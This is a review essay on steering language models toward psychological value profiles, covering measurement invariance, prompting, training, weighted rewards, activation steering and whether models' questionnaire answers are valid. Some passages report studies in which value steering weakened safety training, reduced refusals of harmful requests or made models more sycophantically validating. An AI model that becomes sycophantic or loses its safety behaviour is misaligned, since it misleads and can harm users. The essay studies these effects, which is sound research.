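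Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed comparability test does not show why two countries differ, and a test can fail over differences too small to matter. But the reason often makes no difference when building target profiles. If one country's answers bunch at the top because the scale has no higher option, a model that follows a profile built from those answers will understate how much people there disagree.

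Under the formative view, purity is only the sum of the answers to the six questions, so there is no underlying concern for a chatbot to respect in situations the questions don't mention. A developer would have to defend each question as a guide to behaviour, including the one about preferring natural medicines. Most proposals for target profiles depend on a score applying to new requests, so they need the reflective view and have to pass its tests.

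A reasonable middle course is to ask how large the intercept shifts would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Shifts averaging 0.2 points could account for all of a 0.2-point difference between two countries on authority, but they would leave most of a 1.5-point difference intact.

### Which uses need which level

How much all this matters depends on what the developer intends to compare.

| Use of the scores | What the developer compares | Invariance needed across countries |
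|---|---|---|
| Tailoring replies to one user from that user's own answers | The user's values with one another | None, provided that no norms or training data come from another country |
| Reproducing one country's answers to particular survey questions | Answers | None |
| Checking whether purity predicts a preference for cautious advice equally strongly in two countries | Relationships | Metric |
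| Giving each country its own profile on a common scale | Average levels | Scalar |
| Averaging people from many countries into one global profile | Levels | Scalar |

A global average used as a target needs scalar invariance. Without it, people who answer a translation that makes a question easier to endorse would pull the target in their direction because of the translator's wording. The problem is worse when comparing a population's profile with a language model's, because the model is a very different kind of respondent.

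Personalisation for one user is safe in its simplest form. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method works from a user's own centred scores, so it needs the questionnaire to work in that user's language, but not to work identically in others. A later step can still introduce an unintended comparison between countries. Suppose a developer collects ratings from American users and learns that people who score 4 on purity prefer cautious answers about sex. The chatbot is then used by someone from a country where the purity questions have intercepts half a point higher. With loadings of 0.8, this user's 4 reflects a concern for purity 0.625 units weaker than an American's 4, so the chatbot will be too cautious.

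One remedy is to subtract the national average from each user's score. This removes any shift in the intercepts, but it also removes every real difference between the countries, so an average Nigerian and an average Swede get the same purity score even if one public cares far more about purity than the other. For many personal questions that may be an acceptable loss, since a tailored reply often needs to reflect how the user departs from local norms. The resulting scores are useless to a developer who wants to know the local norms themselves. That developer has to use adjusted averages and show how far the national profiles move when different questions serve as anchors. With MFQ-2, present evidence also supports leaving purity out of the comparison.

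## Turning a target profile into model behaviour

Steering means shifting a model's behaviour toward a chosen target, such as a value profile. A developer can do this by describing the target in a prompt, training the model on it, or altering the model's internal activity while it writes. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the profile to choose among finished replies.

A numerical target profile is useful only if differences in its scores change the model's behaviour. If a model behaves the same way for a 4.5 on care as for a 3.5, the exact score adds nothing to the word "caring".

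### Describing the profile in a prompt

The method that requires the fewest resources is to add a description of the profile to the model's standing instructions. The model's parameters stay the same, and the description influences each reply as any other instruction would.

In an early test, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) looked for one-sentence prompts that would make GPT-3 favour a particular moral foundation. As they describe in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, they gave the model the moral foundations questionnaire with each prompt, asking every question 50 times and keeping the most common answer. For each foundation, they selected the prompt that raised that foundation's score most relative to the others. They then used the selected prompts in conversations with the model about giving to the charity Save the Children. If it agreed to donate, they gave it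 a choice of five amounts between $10 and $250.

| Prompt chosen to raise | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Care | $88 |
| Fairness | $108 |
| Loyalty | $145 |
| Authority | $98 |
| Purity | $112 |
| No prompt | $93 |

The prompts changed what the model did, but the moral foundations don't easily explain the pattern. The charity helps children in need, yet the care prompt produced the smallest average donation, 39% below the average for the loyalty prompt. The sentence that raised the purity score most was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which has little to do with purity. Abdulhai and colleagues also found no prompt that raised the fairness score without raising the care score.

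Political labels worked even less well. GPT-3 usually declined to donate when told that it was politically conservative, and its average donation fell to $24, although American conservatives give more than liberals in research that Abdulhai and colleagues cite. The label also made the model's questionnaire scores less like those of real conservatives than they were with no prompt. It reduced the weight the model gave to fairness, which human conservatives rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

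Models newer than GPT-3 follow such instructions more readily. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) told several open-weight models to express one of 15 values, such as honesty or empathy, while writing about political topics. In instruction-trained models, the share of replies expressing the requested value rose from about 3% to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model. The prompt did not have this effect on models without that training.

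This shows that a prompt can make a named value appear more often, but balancing six or ten values in set proportions is harder. Models can also state socially desirable values but fail to preserve them in the advice they then write, as *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* describes.

### Training a model to answer as a profile would

In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) tried to build ten Schwartz value scores, each between 1 and 6, into the model itself. They used these scores and a collection of arguments labelled with the values they express to train the model on two tasks.

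In one task, the model learned which arguments a person with a given profile would make. If the person scored at least 3 on every value an argument expressed, the model learned to write "I would say" before it, and otherwise "I would not say". For example, the argument that Marta should take a job abroad because the higher salary would help her family expresses both power and benevolence. She scores 5.5 on benevolence but only 2.5 on power, so the model learns that she would not say it. This rule discards most of her profile. Power is her only score below 3, so the model learns that she would make every argument that does not appeal to power, even when two of them reach opposite conclusions.

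The other task kept more detail. The model learned to rate how much an argument was "like me" on a six-point scale, trained on the person's score for the relevant value. When a score fell between two points, the training data mixed them in proportion, so a score of 5.2 became a 5 in 80% of cases and a 6 in 20%.

Kang and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, for each of 128 profiles. Of these, 100 came from clusters of similar people among 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey, and 28 were national averages. The table compares the trained copies with models that received the same profile and definitions of the values in a prompt. It shows the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 (lower is better).

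| Task | Trained LLaMA-7B | Prompted LLaMA-7B | Prompted ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering Schwartz's questionnaire | 0.034 | 0.189 | 0.146 |
| Choosing everyday behaviour | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.127 |
| Answering other survey questions | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.169 |

On the questionnaire, training cut the typical error from about 2.2 points to 0.9 on the six-point scale, which is still larger than the half-point gap between Marta's benevolence and universalism scores. The questionnaire also used the same six answer options as the second training task, so the model had practised the format.

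Most of that gain disappeared when the task changed to everyday behaviour. The trained and prompted versions of LLaMA-7B performed almost equally well, and the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the ten values. The test compared the target score for each value with the share of scenarios in which the model chose the option in line with that value. It did not involve real people's behaviour, and in effect assumed that someone who is 80% of the way up the benevolence scale acts benevolently 80% of the time.

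The survey questions did use people's real answers, and the trained models did better on them on average. But the prompted LLaMA-7B was closer on questions about democracy, and ChatGPT was closer on politics. A model can therefore reproduce a person's questionnaire scores quite well and still predict poorly what that person would do or think about a particular issue.

### Training toward a point

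Kang and colleagues trained the model on examples of what a person might say. Yao and colleagues instead proposed using their Value FULCRA data to score the model's own replies and reward those close to the target profile.

The responses in those data answer 2,500 questions that people had written to provoke unsafe behaviour. The labels began as judgements on 58 narrow value items, which Yao and colleagues grouped into Schwartz's ten values. One question was how much hitmen cost. One response warned that hiring a hitman is illegal and offered help, and it scored +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. Another listed prices, and it scored +1 on achievement, because it completed the task, and −1 on conformity and security.

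Yao and colleagues then trained smaller language models to predict these labels, so that a computer could score any new reply. Let fᵢ(y) be the predicted score of reply y on value i, and let tᵢ be the target. If distance is the sum of the absolute gaps, the reward is

reward(y) = −Σᵢ |tᵢ − fᵢ(y)|.

A reply gets a reward of zero if it matches the target exactly and a negative reward otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes higher-reward replies more likely. The 2023 paper only proposed this last step. A later algorithm, BaseAlign, implemented it, and *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* extended BaseAlign to other lists of values.

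The most accurate scoring model in the 2023 paper predicted 83.2% of the labels correctly. Its accuracy was above 90% for tradition, stimulation, hedonism and power, but only 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence. The figures for stimulation and hedonism probably overstate the scorer's ability. These values rarely came up in the conversations, so a scorer that nearly always answered "no connection" would usually be right. The errors on benevolence are more serious, because a model trained with the scorer learns to produce whatever the scorer wrongly labels as benevolence.

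The data also suit safety better than pluralism. Safe responses mostly supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe ones mostly opposed them. When Yao and colleagues used their scorer to compare five chatbots, it gave the same broad ranking as an ordinary reward model and a separate safety test. This agreement is useful evidence that the labels track harm, but almost every user would want a safe chatbot, so questions about hitmen are little help in deciding how Marta's chatbot should differ from her neighbour's.

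The distance formula has another weakness if it covers all ten values in every reply. Suppose Marta's target for power is −1. A recipe for soup has no connection with power, so it scores 0 and loses a point. A recipe with a gibe about people who chase promotions scores −1 and loses nothing, so training would reward the gibe. Limiting the distance to values relevant to the question avoids this, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's choice of two values for each reply is one way to do so.

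### Choosing among finished replies

A developer can use the same idea of distance without any training. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question and several finished replies. For each attribute in turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and scored every reply between 0 and 1, using five similar examples that people had labelled. A simple program then picked the reply whose scores were closest to the target in straight-line distance.

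One of the two datasets contains moral questions from Reddit, with chatbot replies. Three people labelled each reply for six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity). The other dataset contains ordinary chatbot requests, with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table shows how often each method picked the reply whose human labels were nearest to the target. Picking at random between two replies would be right half the time.

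| Attributes | Model size | Target described in the prompt | Choice by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral foundations | 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Helpfulness and style | 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Helpfulness and style | 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Choosing by distance beat prompting every time, but it was still wrong about 40% of the time on the moral foundations. Using a much larger model considerably improved results for helpfulness and style, but barely improved them for the moral foundations. The moral labels come from only three annotators, which may limit how well any model can do.

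Prompting worked less well for low targets than for high ones. When free to choose, the models tended to pick replies that scored high on the moral attributes, and a prompt asking for low scores did not overcome this tendency. The program that compares distances has no such tendency, so it did about equally well on high and low targets. It can also use one set of scores for all 117,649 possible targets, which come from six attributes with seven levels each.

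A low score in these data, however, means that a reply violates a foundation, whereas a low questionnaire score means that the foundation matters little to the person. Each annotator gave +1 if the reply agreed with a moral rule linked to the foundation, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if the foundation was irrelevant. Adams and colleagues added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1, so an irrelevant foundation scores 0.5 and a reply that violates it scores close to 0. Marta's questionnaire score of 1.5 out of 5 for purity becomes 0.125 on the same scale, so the program will rank a reply that mocks religious food rules above one that never mentions them. A developer could avoid this by treating her scores as importance weights, but Adams and colleagues leave weighted attributes to future work.

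One intended use is medical triage, where doctors and patients may weigh fairness or the chance of benefit differently, but the paper did not test it. Brian Hu, one of its authors, had led an earlier project that steered models on triage decisions by describing six decision-making attributes in a prompt. The distance method outperformed this kind of prompting on the paper's two datasets, but that ranking might not hold in a hospital.

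### Weighted rewards

If a profile shows how much each value matters, a developer can use its numbers directly as weights. The developer trains one reward model for each of the k values. For benevolence, raters might choose the more benevolent of two replies instead of the one they prefer. The combined reward for a person with profile v is

r_v = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + v_k r_k, or Σ v_k r_k for short.

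Here r₁ is the score from the first reward model and v₁ is the weight the person gives to the first value. The reward models are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ from person to person.

This example returns to the question about the ailing father, with three values and invented scores. Marta's weights are her centred Schwartz scores. Jonas, another invented user, cares more about independence and less about security than she does.

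| Value | Reply A: go home | Reply B: take the job | Marta's weight | Jonas's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-direction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Security | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For Marta, reply A totals 1.5 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.85, and reply B totals 1.65. For Jonas, A totals 0.45 and B totals 1.40. Each reply has the same scores for both users, but Marta's chatbot learns to prefer A and Jonas's learns to prefer B.

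Measurement error could easily reverse Marta's result. If her true weight on benevolence were 1.0 instead of 1.5, A would score 1.40 and B would score 1.45. Errors of half a point are normal with a short questionnaire. The result also depends on the scale of each reward model's scores. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural scale, so if the benevolence scores are spread twice as widely as the others, benevolence counts double for everybody. The weights are meaningful only if developers first put the scores on a common scale.

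Weights also behave differently from a target point. With a positive weight on benevolence, more benevolence always increases the reward, however much the reply already shows. A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. Suppose that going home scores 1 on benevolence and 0 on self-direction, taking the job scores 0 and 1, and dividing the year between the two scores 0.45 on each. With positive weights a and b, the compromise gets a reward of 0.45(a + b). The better of the other two gets the larger of a and b, which is at least 0.5(a + b), so the compromise is never selected. With a target point of (0.5, 0.5), the compromise is selected because it lies 0.07 from the target, while the two extremes each lie 0.71 away.

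Retraining a chatbot for every user would be very expensive. One shortcut, "rewarded soups", is to train a separate copy of the model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants. According to Adams and colleagues, reward models with several objectives still need extensive training for each set of goals. An algorithm can also find reward dimensions in preference data, so the goals do not have to be values from psychology.

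Some newer training methods adjust the reward weights automatically, which would override the target profile. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes a method that, when a reward combines several criteria, shifts weight toward those on which the model has most room to improve. Starting from two distinct sets of weights, it ended with very similar ones (cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions). That is reassuring when everyone wants the same good answer and the initial weights were guesses. But if the weights represented Marta's and Jonas's values, the method would gradually make their chatbots alike.

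### Changing the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. Call one such list h. Activation steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αd,

where d is a direction that the developer associates with a value and α is how far to push. The parameters do not change, and the developer can switch the push on or off for each request.

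To find d, the developer needs texts that express the value and texts that do not. The simplest method averages h over each group and subtracts one average from the other. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when they asked GPT-4o for texts about security, many concerned online and financial security, while the contrasting texts rarely mentioned those topics. With these texts, d would partly represent computers and money. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o generate roughly 100 matched pairs of texts for each of Schwartz's ten values. Both texts in a pair kept the same situation and sentence structure as far as possible, but the characters acted on opposite values.

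They then trained a simple classifier that uses h to distinguish the two kinds of text. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and converts the result into a probability P that the text expresses the value. P rises fastest when h moves in the direction of w, so Jin and colleagues used w, scaled to length 1, as d.

They also calculated the smallest push that would raise the probability to a chosen level P₀:

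α = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)] / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If w·h + b is −1, the classifier gives the text a 27% chance of expressing security. To reach 90% when ‖w‖ is 2, the required push is (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6. Text that already passes the threshold needs no push.

Jin and colleagues applied steering in most layers but left out the last five, where it made the writing less fluent. They also added a gate, a separate classifier that allows steering only when the request involves values. The gate prevented most of the loss in accuracy that steering caused on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 47.6% without steering, 27.2% with steering but no gate, and 45.5% with both. Guessing would score about 25%.

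Three people compared replies from the new steering method with those from other methods. They judged that the new method put the intended value first in 79% to 87% of cases, against 47% to 52% for the simpler method of subtracting averages and 30% to 43% for a role-playing prompt. The new method still worked when the model was prompted to play someone who rejected the value. Operators who want to enforce a value will welcome that, but users may not want the model to override their instructions.

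These results cover one value at a time, and the test measured only whether the reply prioritised that value. The size of the push depends on the classifier's threshold, not on anyone's questionnaire score. Jin and colleagues report that preliminary attempts to combine several values were disappointing, because it was hard to make the text reflect particular weights. So far, their method can make Marta's chatbot favour benevolence, but not give it three times the weight of security.

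Outsiders also cannot use activation steering on a closed model, because it requires access to the model's hidden activations, h. With most leading commercial models, users and independent developers can only write prompts and choose among finished replies.

### What else moves when one value moves

Steering a model toward one value can also shift it on others. This is easiest to see in activation steering. If d₁ and d₂ are the directions for two values, both of length 1, a push of α along d₁ also moves the model by α(d₁·d₂) along d₂. The product d₁·d₂ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and it is zero only if they are at right angles. With a similarity of 0.5, for example, a push of 2 along d₁ would also move the model by 1 along d₂. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues found similar directions for some values that Schwartz places in opposition, including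 security and self-direction. Pushing a cautious user's chatbot toward security could therefore make it encourage independence too.

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) looks for causal links between values inside models, partly because steering each of many dimensions separately is impractical. If developers knew these links, they could move several values by steering one. Until then, steering one value can change others unexpectedly. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good.

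Arora and colleagues provide the broadest test of side effects. They trained eight versions of three open-weight models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters each, on one value at a time. For each value, they selected existing pairs of chatbot replies in which exactly one reply expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that reply even if the original raters had rejected it. They chose traits such as honesty, curiosity and privacy instead of Schwartz's values, which in their view presume an agent with coherent preferences about the world and are hard to express in a conversation. Their results are therefore only indirectly relevant to psychological profiles, although empathy and fairness are close to two of the moral foundations.

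Related values rose together. Models steered toward justice also expressed more fairness, and those steered toward creativity expressed more innovation. Steering toward deception largely failed in models that already had safety training, and their replies mostly expressed transparency and accountability.

The same setting also affected some values much more than others. Arora and colleagues varied how far training could move a model from its starting point. Between the tightest and loosest settings, the share of replies expressing fairness rose from 39% to 82% and privacy from 12% to 50%, but justice rose only from 50% to 59%. A developer who wants fairness and justice at equal strength would therefore have to calibrate the training separately for each value and each model.

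Some effects of steering had no obvious connection with the chosen value. The steered models used more empathetic and validating language than the originals, whichever of the 15 values Arora and colleagues chose. Even a profile that doesn't include warmth might therefore produce a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

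The effect of steering on safety depended on the value. When Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, steering toward empathy, honesty or legality made them refuse more often, and steering toward violence or deception made them refuse less often. Steering toward creativity reduced refusals more than either violence or deception did, although few people would consider creativity dangerous.

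*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on Schwartz's values were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without such training. They were only slightly more prone to it than models that had been through other kinds of fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the damage came from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Several of the researchers had also helped develop the Value FULCRA data and the method of Kang and colleagues.

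The rest seems to come from successful steering. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models write in accordance with the values they have learned, and that this can amplify harm. Particular values correlated with particular kinds of risk, in ways that psychological research could help explain. A model that accurately represents someone who values power over others will sometimes give advice that harms other people. More accurate steering would not remove this risk and could increase it, so someone has to decide which targets to permit. Choi and colleagues propose adding instructions to the prompt to make such models safer.

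The two studies are compatible, because Arora and colleagues saw safer behaviour mainly with values that most people would call benign, whereas a real profile also gives some weight to power, achievement and hedonism, which are on Schwartz's list. Both studies used fairly small models or training methods older than those behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the size of these effects in current systems is uncertain.

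## Whether language models share the human structure of values

Comparing a person's profile with a model's requires scores for the model, and the easiest way to get them is to give the model the same questionnaire. Suppose a chatbot averages 4.5 on the six care questions of the MFQ-2, the same score as Marta. Researchers can treat Marta's score as a measure of one trait because people's answers to these questions tend to vary together. If a model's answers do not vary together, its 4.5 is only an average of six answers and does not measure a single trait.

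Whether language models share the human structure of values is again a question of invariance, with people as one group and models as the other. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same standard used to compare countries. If the human factors do not appear in the models' answers at all, even configural invariance has probably failed.

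Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, but a single language model may give the same answer every time. Some researchers therefore prompt one model to play many characters, which shows whether it can imitate the variation among people. Others compare many models, which shows how the models differ.

### Personality tests

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, took the first approach with the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-question test, each time prompting the model to play one of 100 characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. People's answers to this test sort the questions into five clear groups, one for each trait,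 but the models' answers did not do so under any of the prompts.

When the characters' earlier answers stayed in the model's context, the comparative fit index for the five-factor model was 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. Human data from a similar test reached only 0.71, also far below the conventional threshold of 0.95, so the fit statistics are weaker evidence than the missing groups.

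Part of the problem was that the models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". To put both answers on one scale, researchers subtract the second from 6. A respondent who answers 4 to both then scores 4 on one and 2 on the other, a gap of two points. In a separate test, Sühr and colleagues found an average gap close to zero among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and roughly 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of the people.

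*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites a more extreme result. People's scores on oppositely worded questions had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82, as they should, but language models' scores had correlations of +0.61 to +0.81. Response habits accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in people's answers and 81% to 90% in the models'.

A tendency to agree is a particular problem for the MFQ-2, because agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises a score. A model with this tendency will look strongly committed to care, purity and every other foundation, and the questionnaire has no reversed statements to help detect it. Researchers can centre the scores or use a task that makes it impossible to agree with everything. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) takes the second approach by having people and models sort the same value statements under the same constraints, so ranking one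 statement higher means ranking another lower.

The usual reliability statistics do not reveal these problems. Sühr and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, higher than the 0.87 for humans. Reliability shows that the answers within a scale vary together, but not why. If a single tendency, such as sounding pleasant, drives all the answers, every scale will look reliable even though none measures its own trait.

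More recent studies suggest that something like this happens. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that they differed mainly along one dimension. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for employees answering workplace surveys. The models' answers kept the human structure on questions about work performance, but on a survey of work engagement, ten models matched it no better than chance. Models also tended to merge subscales that people keep apart.

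*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that checking a test's factor structure is unnecessary if its scores agree with other measures of the same trait, differ from measures of other traits and predict behaviour. This is a sensible position for a developer who only wants predictions, but it depends on whether the scores do predict behaviour. The paper also found clearer factor structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

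### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory allows a more specific test because it predicts which values should rise and fall together. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-question version to six models, 300 times for each kind of prompt. They calculated the correlations between the 19 values and drew maps that placed strongly correlated values close together. They then rotated each map to fit one based on Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data and measured the misfit as the sum of the squared gaps between the two, so zero would mean that the maps were identical.

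The table shows the misfit for five of the models at the setting that makes their answers least random. For the last column, each prompt included an instruction to answer as a person who emphasizes one value, such as protecting nature or obeying rules.

| Model | Questionnaire only | Name given | Age, gender, job and hobby given | One value given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
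| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

When the prompt assigned no character, the models' answers either barely varied or contradicted one another on questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues concluded that models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. When the prompt included one value, the models' answers showed the circular structure of values found in humans.

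The reason is fairly simple. When the prompt named one value, the models also gave high scores to its neighbours on the circle and low scores to the values opposite, and the scores roughly followed a sine wave. Suppose that the prompt names the value at angle a, and that the value at angle θ then gets a score of cos(θ − a). If the named values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between the values at θ₁ and θ₂ across all the runs is

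correlation = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

The correlation between two values is close to 1 for neighbours on the circle, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The circle therefore appears whenever researchers give the model an even spread of characters and the model has learned which values go together.

A system can have knowledge of how human values are structured without having any priorities. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) recovered Schwartz's dimensions from embeddings of the survey questions, which are lists of numbers that represent the questions' meaning, without using anyone's answers. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides some evidence from inside models. It compared the internal directions behind the values a model expresses by default with those behind the values it expresses when prompted.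 The part common to both formed groups like Schwartz's, but the part that differed did not.

This finding is useful for steering because, given a prompt in which Marta prizes benevolence, a model can probably infer that she also cares about universalism. It doesn't show the model's own value profile, because the priorities came from the prompt.

Models also tend to rank the values in the same order as people do on average, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The rank correlation was above 0.8 in many of the tests by Rozen and colleagues. But this order is similar across most societies, so a model can reproduce it without reproducing how values vary from person to person.

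When researchers derive value dimensions from models' own text, the results only partly match Schwartz's values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* found five factors. Social responsibility correlated with Schwartz's benevolence at 0.65, and self-competence correlated with his achievement value at 0.66. Rationality did not correlate strongly with any of his values, so a profile limited to his list would miss one way models differ.

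### Moral foundations across 19 countries

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to a small and a large model from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered 50 times as a person from each of 19 countries, and Münker compared the results with human answers to the same questionnaire. The table shows the average difference across the countries.

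| Family | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.64 | 2.01 |
| Mistral | 3.49 | 1.04 |
| Qwen | 0.82 | 1.14 |

Mistral was the only family in which the larger model was closer to people. The size of the gaps is hard to interpret, because two average answers on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot differ by more than 4, yet Münker reports a gap of 4.79 for the small Mistral model playing Egyptians. The figures may be totals over several scores. They are useful for ranking the models, but not for telling how many points a model was off.

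Münker concludes that models understate moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than others. The results support the first claim for only some models. Changing the country made a statistically significant difference on just 2 of the 36 questions for the small Mistral model and 21 for the small Llama, but on at least 32 for the large Mistral and both Qwen models. The answers of these last three models did not always shift in the right direction.

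The second claim looks even weaker, because a simple preference for the West does not explain the errors. Averaged over all six models, the gap was smaller for the five African countries (about 1.42) than for the five European ones (1.57). Japan had by far the largest gap, at 2.97, and the gaps for Latin American countries were also large.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models can vary their answers by culture. It gave three open-weight models more detailed cultural descriptions, which included religiosity and national pride. The models' scores on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) varied clearly with culture, while their scores on the individualizing foundations hardly changed. Human averages also vary most on the binding foundations, so the models roughly matched the human pattern.

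A model's moral profile also depends on the language of the questionnaire. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models the original moral questionnaire in six languages and got different profiles from the same model. The paper bases its conclusions about the models' values mainly on the decisions the models made and uses the questionnaire as a supplement.

### Moral foundations against an American baseline

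Kirgis compared 21 models with an American sample from 2015, using short descriptions of wrongdoing instead of self-descriptions. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. A general tendency to give high or low ratings could not explain differences in both directions. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that many loyalty dilemmas pit loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly.

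More capable models showed a wider gap at almost every provider. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the trend may not have continued in 2026. It is unclear whether the cause is capability itself or the training newer models receive.

The correlations between the foundations partly matched those found in humans. Models that were strict about loyalty also tended to be strict about authority and purity, as the theory predicts. However, care correlated strongly with purity and authority but not with fairness, which the theory pairs it with. Kirgis thinks this is because all providers train their models to avoid toxic content.

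*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal representations of loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models it examined, while purity was distinct in 12. Steering such a model toward loyalty may therefore also steer it toward authority. The overlap does not necessarily depart from human morality, since the links between foundations also differ between societies.

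### How far answers change with the format

A model's score should not depend on incidental details of the question if it is to serve as m in the distance formula. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Political Compass, an online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions and has no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had used the quiz on language models, ten of which had pressed the models to choose an answer.

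Many models declined to answer when they were not forced to choose. Three of the four GPT versions tested never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave only one. Most of the unusable replies said that an AI has no personal opinions, and many set out arguments for both sides. Researchers who forced a choice were therefore measuring answers the models would not normally have given.

The wording of the prompt affected the answers even when the models did choose. Across ten near-identical versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

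Röttger and colleagues then asked the two models to write freely, for example in a blog post, but take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any, which fits the tendency to agree that Sühr and colleagues had found in questionnaires.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared this instability with real differences between countries. It gave five leading models 180 opinion questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the option's number instead of its text. In the human data, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these changes often moved the average answer by more than that. On the five-point scale of the MFQ-2, 0.114 is nearly half a point.

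They also re-examined a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model again favoured some countries when they left out a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when they offered one.

The direction in which a model leans is more stable than how far it leans. When Röttger and colleagues rephrased questions for two models, neither left its quarter of the Political Compass, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models lean the same way across different political tests. It may therefore be safe to conclude that a model puts less weight on loyalty than most Americans do, even when it is not safe to conclude that the model scores 2.7 on loyalty, and a target profile requires specific scores like this one.

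### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Stable answers about values are of little use if the model acts differently. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, with each option reflecting a different Schwartz value. Ten models from American and Chinese companies answered these questions and a 40-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. So did 47 Americans, though each answered only a sample of the Reddit-based questions.

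The values in the questionnaire correlated weakly with those in the choices, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, a small difference. People also fail to act on what they say they value, so a mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices does not by itself show that models are unlike people.

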